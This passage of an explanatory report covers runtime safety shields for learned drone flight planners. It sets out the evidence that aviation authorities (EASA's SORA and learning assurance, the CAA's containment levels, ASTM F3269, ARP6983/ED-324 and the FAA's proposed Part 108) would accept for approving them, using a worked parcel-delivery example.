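The same work considers controllers that propose a new command whenever the filter rejects one. Suppose a filter working from a poor position estimate wrongly accepts 1 percent of unsafe commands. A controller that made 50 independent unsafe proposals would have at least one accepted 39 percent of the time. Most analyses omit this risk because they assume a single proposal per time step.

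A shield can also act earlier when the drone's position is less certain. Lin and colleagues calculated how long their rover could safely drive in the dark before it had to switch on its headlights, which reset the position error to zero. The same calculation could determine when a drone should stop and wait for a better satellite fix. But acting early can delay the mission. Lee's first shield slowed the drone whenever the network's predictions looked unreliable, which held it to 1 metre per second for 18 seconds per mission and caused timeouts, so Lee turned the slowdown off.

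Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, compared two ways of being cautious. They simulated about 65 delivery drones on crossing routes. A learned policy kept the drones apart by changing their speeds, but it had trained with accurate positions. The researchers then added position errors of up to 60 metres, chosen to hide danger. Both remedies started from the most dangerous positions consistent with the readings. One was a shield that overrode the policy's commands, and it barely reduced the number of near-collisions. The other passed the dangerous positions to the policy and let it react:

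| Position errors | Near-collisions per run, policy alone | With worst-case positions as input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Half strength | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Full strength | 0.67 | 0.08 |

Zongo and Wei attribute the difference to the time horizon of each component. Their shield checked only the next second, and it interrupted the whole sequences of speed changes that the policy had learned. A shield with a longer horizon might have done better. Correcting the policy's input gives no guarantee by itself, because its success depends on how the policy reacts. Zongo and Wei accept that an authority that demands proof might still prefer the shield.

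When positions were accurate, the worst-case input quadrupled near-collisions from 0.02 to 0.08 per run. The designer therefore has to match the assumed error to the location. Zongo and Wei suggest assuming 70 to 100 percent of the maximum error between tall buildings and 40 to 50 percent in suburbs, so a delivery drone flying between the two would have to change the setting on the way.

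## What evidence aviation authorities accept

Before the delivery company can fly the parcel route, it must give an aviation authority acceptable evidence that the drone will stay where it is allowed to fly. Authorities ask for more evidence as the risk rises. They built most of their methods around software that people write line by line.

### Why conventional certification does not fit a network

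Engineers who write software for airliners follow a standard called DO-178C in the United States and ED-12C in Europe. They write down what the software must do, break this into detailed requirements, and write code for each one. A reviewer must be able to trace the code to the requirements and the requirements to tests. They also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. If no test runs a line, either a test is missing or the line serves no requirement and must be removed. The amount of work depends on the software's design assurance level, which ranges from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, through D, where it would have minor effects, to E, where it would have none.

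A hand-written height limit fits this scheme well. One line of code can implement the requirement that the drone stop climbing at 117 metres, and two tests, at 116 and 118 metres, run both of that line's branches.

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, explains why the usual certification evidence doesn't suit a trained network. Every input passes through all of a network's neurons, so a single test can reach 100 percent coverage without revealing much about the network's behaviour. Nobody can trace a weight to the requirement it serves. Engineers also have to convert the trained network to run on a small onboard processor, which may change it slightly.

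Reviewers can use DO-178C to assess the code that does the network's arithmetic and a hand-written shield, but they can't use it to judge the learned weights.

### Containment in the SORA

In Europe, the company would normally support its application with a Specific Operations Risk Assessment, or SORA. EASA's *AMC and GM to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) contains version 2.5 of the method, whose target is fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. The operator scores the risk to people on the ground and to other aircraft. Together, the scores determine a level from I to VI, called the SAIL, and higher levels require more evidence.

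The operator also defines an operational volume, which consists of the planned flight area and a margin for contingency manoeuvres. Around it lies a ground risk buffer, where a drone that has left the volume should come down. Containment is the assurance that the drone stays inside the volume. Britain uses the SORA too, and *COR*, from the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), has three levels of containment:

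| Level | Leaving the operational volume | Leaving the ground risk buffer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | less than once in 1,000 flight hours | no separate requirement |
| Medium | less than once in 1,000 flight hours | no single failure may cause it |
| High | less than once in 10,000 flight hours | no single failure may cause it |

At every level, the operator must end the flight immediately if the drone leaves the volume. An applicant may argue from the design instead of showing a rate. At the low and medium levels, the argument must show that no probable single failure would take the drone out of the volume. At the high level, it must also cover remote failures, which will occur in a whole fleet but probably never in a given drone.

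The design argument takes much less work than counting exits. By the 3/*N* rule, the company would need 3,000 flight hours without an exit to support the limit of one exit per 1,000 flight hours. A six-kilometre flight at 15 metres per second takes 400 seconds, so the company would need 27,000 deliveries, or 270,000 for the high level. For the design argument at low level, the CAA may accept a written explanation of how the system works, with diagrams. At medium and high level, the applicant must also use flight tests or a validated simulation to show that the procedures for ending the flight work.

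From medium level up, developers must follow a standard acceptable to the CAA for any software whose errors could directly take the drone beyond the ground risk buffer. If an independent unit ends the flight at the edge of the volume, a bad command from a learned planner can't take the drone past the buffer by itself, so this requirement should apply to the unit and not to the planner. The CAA lists such a unit among the ways to comply, along with a second, independent flight controller for emergencies, a fail-safe health monitor and a tether. The SORA therefore favours a shield, supported by operator procedures. The containment criteria don't require a proof about the network or any record of how the company trained it.

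Containment requirements don't ensure that a drone obeys every airspace rule. A fleet of 100 drones that each fly eight hours a day could leave their operational volumes about 290 times a year and still meet the limit for low and medium containment. EASA also keeps privacy, security and environmental protection out of the SORA, so a route could pass the assessment and still exceed a noise limit. If a company draws the volume to exclude a prison, containment covers the prison's no-fly zone, but not a closure that an authority announces later.

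### ASTM F3269

ASTM published F3269, its standard for runtime assurance, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. The standard applies the Simplex architecture to a "complex function", such as a learned planner, that engineers can't certify in the usual way. The design includes a monitor, a switch, one or more backup manoeuvres, and an input manager that checks the sensor data.

Engineers develop these parts to the level of assurance the operation needs, while the complex function can stay at a lower level. This route supports using a shield more clearly than any other.

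F3269 is voluntary, however, and counts as evidence only where an authority accepts it for a particular aircraft or operation. It also describes an architecture without setting numerical requirements, so the company would still have to work out how far from the boundary the monitor must act and how reliable each part has to be.

### EASA's rules for machine learning

EASA wants evidence about the learning process. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) sorts AI systems by how much human involvement they need. A Level 1 system assists a person, a Level 2 system acts under a person's oversight, and a Level 3 system operates with little or no human intervention in real time. A planner that flies a parcel-delivery drone with nobody steering belongs at Level 3.

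EASA's central idea is learning assurance, a planned process for finding and correcting errors in the training. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, an applicant has to do the following:

1. Show that the data represent the conditions in which the network will work.
2. Measure the network's performance on separate data.
3. Put a number on how much worse the network might do with new inputs.
4. Show that small changes to the inputs don't upset it.
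5. Document how each version came about, so that investigators can trace a fault to its source.

This favours test evidence, supported by records of the development process. EASA is also exploring formal proofs and runtime monitors as ways to comply.

None of this was final in late 2026. EASA published its first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025, partly to meet the EU's AI Act. They cover systems that assist people or work with them. The comment period closed in March, but EASA had not responded to the comments by September, as Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. Reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems appear only in a draft concept paper, on which EASA (2026) took comments until 12 August.

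Bezzecchi and colleagues add that EASA will at first accept only networks that learn from examples with known answers (supervised learning) and finish training before they fly. It will not accept any network at assurance levels A or B. These limits rule out a planner that learned by trial and error but could allow one that imitates an expert.

Evidence for a flight controller has to include flights in which its own commands determine what it observes next, however it was trained. Lee's first forest policy, trained by imitation, was accurate on held-out data but completed no missions, so an accuracy test would have misled an authority.

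### ARP6983 and ED-324

SAE International, an American engineering society, and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft, ARP6983/ED-324. It adds a stage to the usual development process in which the company writes requirements for the network, collects and checks the data, trains the network, and verifies the result. The company then shows that the network performs as well after conversion to the aircraft's processor, and follows DO-178C for the code. Like EASA's guidance, the standard favours test evidence and a well-documented process.

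The committee has worked on these questions since 2019. In August 2025 it planned to publish the standard in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025), but EUROCAE's *WG-114* has since listed it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect the first edition to cover only levels C and D, because the committee hasn't agreed on guidance for A and B. EUROCAE plans a separate study of what reinforcement learning would need, with a target date of 30 June 2027.

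A company that trains its planner by reinforcement learning therefore can't expect much help from this standard soon. Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos, at Delft University of Technology, conclude that existing rules offer no adequate way to show that reinforcement learning systems in air transport comply, and they propose their own requirements.

### The FAA's roadmap

The FAA takes part in the joint committee but is concerned that the draft concentrates on how developers build a network and not enough on the finished product. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA wants the applicant to state how closely the outputs of the network that will fly match the correct ones, how large its error will be on new inputs, and the level of confidence in that estimate. The FAA also asks how much the output changes when an input changes slightly, what the network does outside its intended conditions,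 and whether the data cover all valid inputs. Most of these questions call for testing, although a verification tool could answer the one about sensitivity to small input changes.

In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the FAA plans to use its existing rules wherever they work, begin with low-risk functions, and initially approve only networks that stop learning before they enter service. It regards drones and cargo flights as good places to gain experience. The roadmap has no detailed certification rules. The FAA instead agrees with each applicant on how to show compliance and records the agreement in an "issue paper".

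Collins Aerospace went through this process with a small network that recommends a cruising altitude to airline pilots. It submitted the network's design and intended conditions of use, a description of the data and training, and test results. The FAA approved the method but did not relax its requirements because the network was only one part of a larger system. This precedent shows that an authority can accept a neural network under existing rules. But the function was at level D, since the pilot was free to ignore the advice, so the precedent is far from covering a planner that steers a drone over a town by itself.

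### What Part 108 would ask

Part 108, which the FAA proposed in August 2025, would let American companies fly drones beyond the pilot's sight without negotiating a waiver for each operation. The company would be responsible for the flight, and nobody would need a pilot's licence. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the whole operation, while flight coordinators would watch individual flights and intervene where the design allows.

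The drone's manufacturer would test the design against industry standards that the FAA had accepted, then submit a declaration of compliance. It would not need a conventional type certificate, the approval that an airliner's design requires. Whether a learned planner could qualify would depend largely on the accepted standards. If they included a standard like F3269, the manufacturer could use a shield as its main argument for compliance.

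The FAA would also approve the area of operation. The company would have to submit the area's boundaries, the approximate number of daily flights, the take-off, landing and loading sites, and procedures for a lost radio link. Because people would give the drone only simple commands and not steer it by hand, keeping it inside the area would depend mainly on its automation. The proposal favours the manufacturer's test evidence and the operator's procedures.

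One disputed provision affects what a shield must detect. Ryan explains that crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would sometimes have to give way to drones. The exceptions include aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and heliports, and flights over the most densely populated areas. A shield that relied on radio broadcasts might therefore be enough over farmland but not over a city centre. The FAA reopened comments on this provision in January 2026. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance.

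The White House's regulatory office began reviewing the final rule on 10 July and had not released it by 3 December, four days before the legal deadline. Even after the rule is published, manufacturers will need accepted standards before they can declare compliance. Industry officials in Aviation Week's *Waypoint* call the rule a starting point for commercial drone flights.

### The parcel drone's application

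Suppose the parcel drone is two metres across and can fly at 20 metres per second. A learned planner chooses its velocity, and a hand-written shield limits the commands near the edge of the volume. A separate unit can stop the motors and open a parachute. Suppose also that the risk assessment puts the flight at SAIL III.

EASA requires the company to consider the ground a runaway drone could reach in three minutes at top speed. Here that is 3.6 kilometres, so the 5-kilometre minimum applies. If this area averages 3,000 residents per square kilometre, and buildings would shelter most of them, low containment is enough. On days when 50,000 people fill an open-air stadium within a kilometre of the volume, the company needs medium containment.

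EASA usually accepts the operator's own statement for requirements at the low level, although the authority can ask for more. The operator doesn't have to show that essential components meet an airworthiness design standard until SAIL IV. If the volume is 120 metres high, the basic ground risk buffer is 120 metres wide.

Medium containment takes more work. Under the British wording, the company would have to show the following:

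| Part | What the company has to show on match days |
| --- | --- |
| Learned planner | A bad command alone can't take the drone past the buffer |
| Shield and parachute unit | At least one works independently of the planner, and its developers followed an accepted standard |
| Satellite positioning | Its failure alone can't take the drone past the buffer |
| Procedures for ending the flight | They work in flight tests or a validated simulation |

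The row on positioning is the easiest to overlook. The CAA counts failures of external systems, including satellite navigation. If the planner, the shield and the parachute unit all use the same receiver, one false position could cause errors in all three. The company would need a second source of position data, like the one in NASA's Safeguard.

If the drone needed full certification instead, a shield would not exempt the planner from EASA's learning assurance. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that a network must meet all the requirements of its assigned level, even when it is part of a larger system. The company could argue that the shield justifies a low level for the planner, but it would still have to document the data, training and tests.

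### Does a shield solve the approval problem?

Supporters of shielding believe authorities can approve learned controllers without waiting for the new standards. *ML Applications in Unmanned Aviation Operational Risks and Certification Considerations* argues this for drones, because European approval depends on keeping an operation within agreed limits. A certifiable runtime monitor could guarantee those limits, which would leave the authority less to verify in the network. The containment criteria support this view. At SAIL III, the parcel drone's planner could be a network of any size, trained by any method.

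Critics reply that the shield only moves the burden of proof. The authority now has to trust the shield, its sensors, its model of the aircraft and its zone data, and the earlier examples showed how each can fail. Flight termination, the last line of defence, also creates dangers. DCRO's *Probability of a UAS flyaway* (2025), a critique from an industry group, points out that a termination system without a parachute makes the drone crash, and that one with a parachute can malfunction and leave the drone in water or on a road.

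DCRO also thinks that regulators demand too much containment because SORA 2.5 overstates the danger of a flyaway (DroneXL, *DCRO*, 2025). SORA 2.5 assumes that a drone leaves its volume once in 1,000 flight hours and that the termination system then fails one time in ten, which gives one flyaway in 10,000 hours. DCRO may be right about drones with conventional autopilots, which have flown for years. There is much less experience with learned planners, so the same assumption could be too optimistic for them.

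The critics are right that the planner's behaviour still matters when there is a shield. If a planner would take the drone out of its volume once every 10 flight hours without the shield, the shield may fail at most once in 100 interventions to meet the limit of one exit in 1,000 hours. The company would need about 300 successful interventions in a row to support that figure. If the planner would leave the volume once every hour, the shield may fail at most once in 1,000 interventions, and the company would need about 3,000 successes in a row.

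Even so, moving the burden to the shield usually lightens it, because a shield is much easier to check than a large network. For the parcel drone at low or medium containment, the supporters have the better argument. Their argument weakens at higher risk levels, where an authority wants evidence about every component, and whenever the company retrains the planner. A new planner may reach the boundary more often than the old one, so before relying on the old approval, the company should measure how often the shield intervenes with the new planner.
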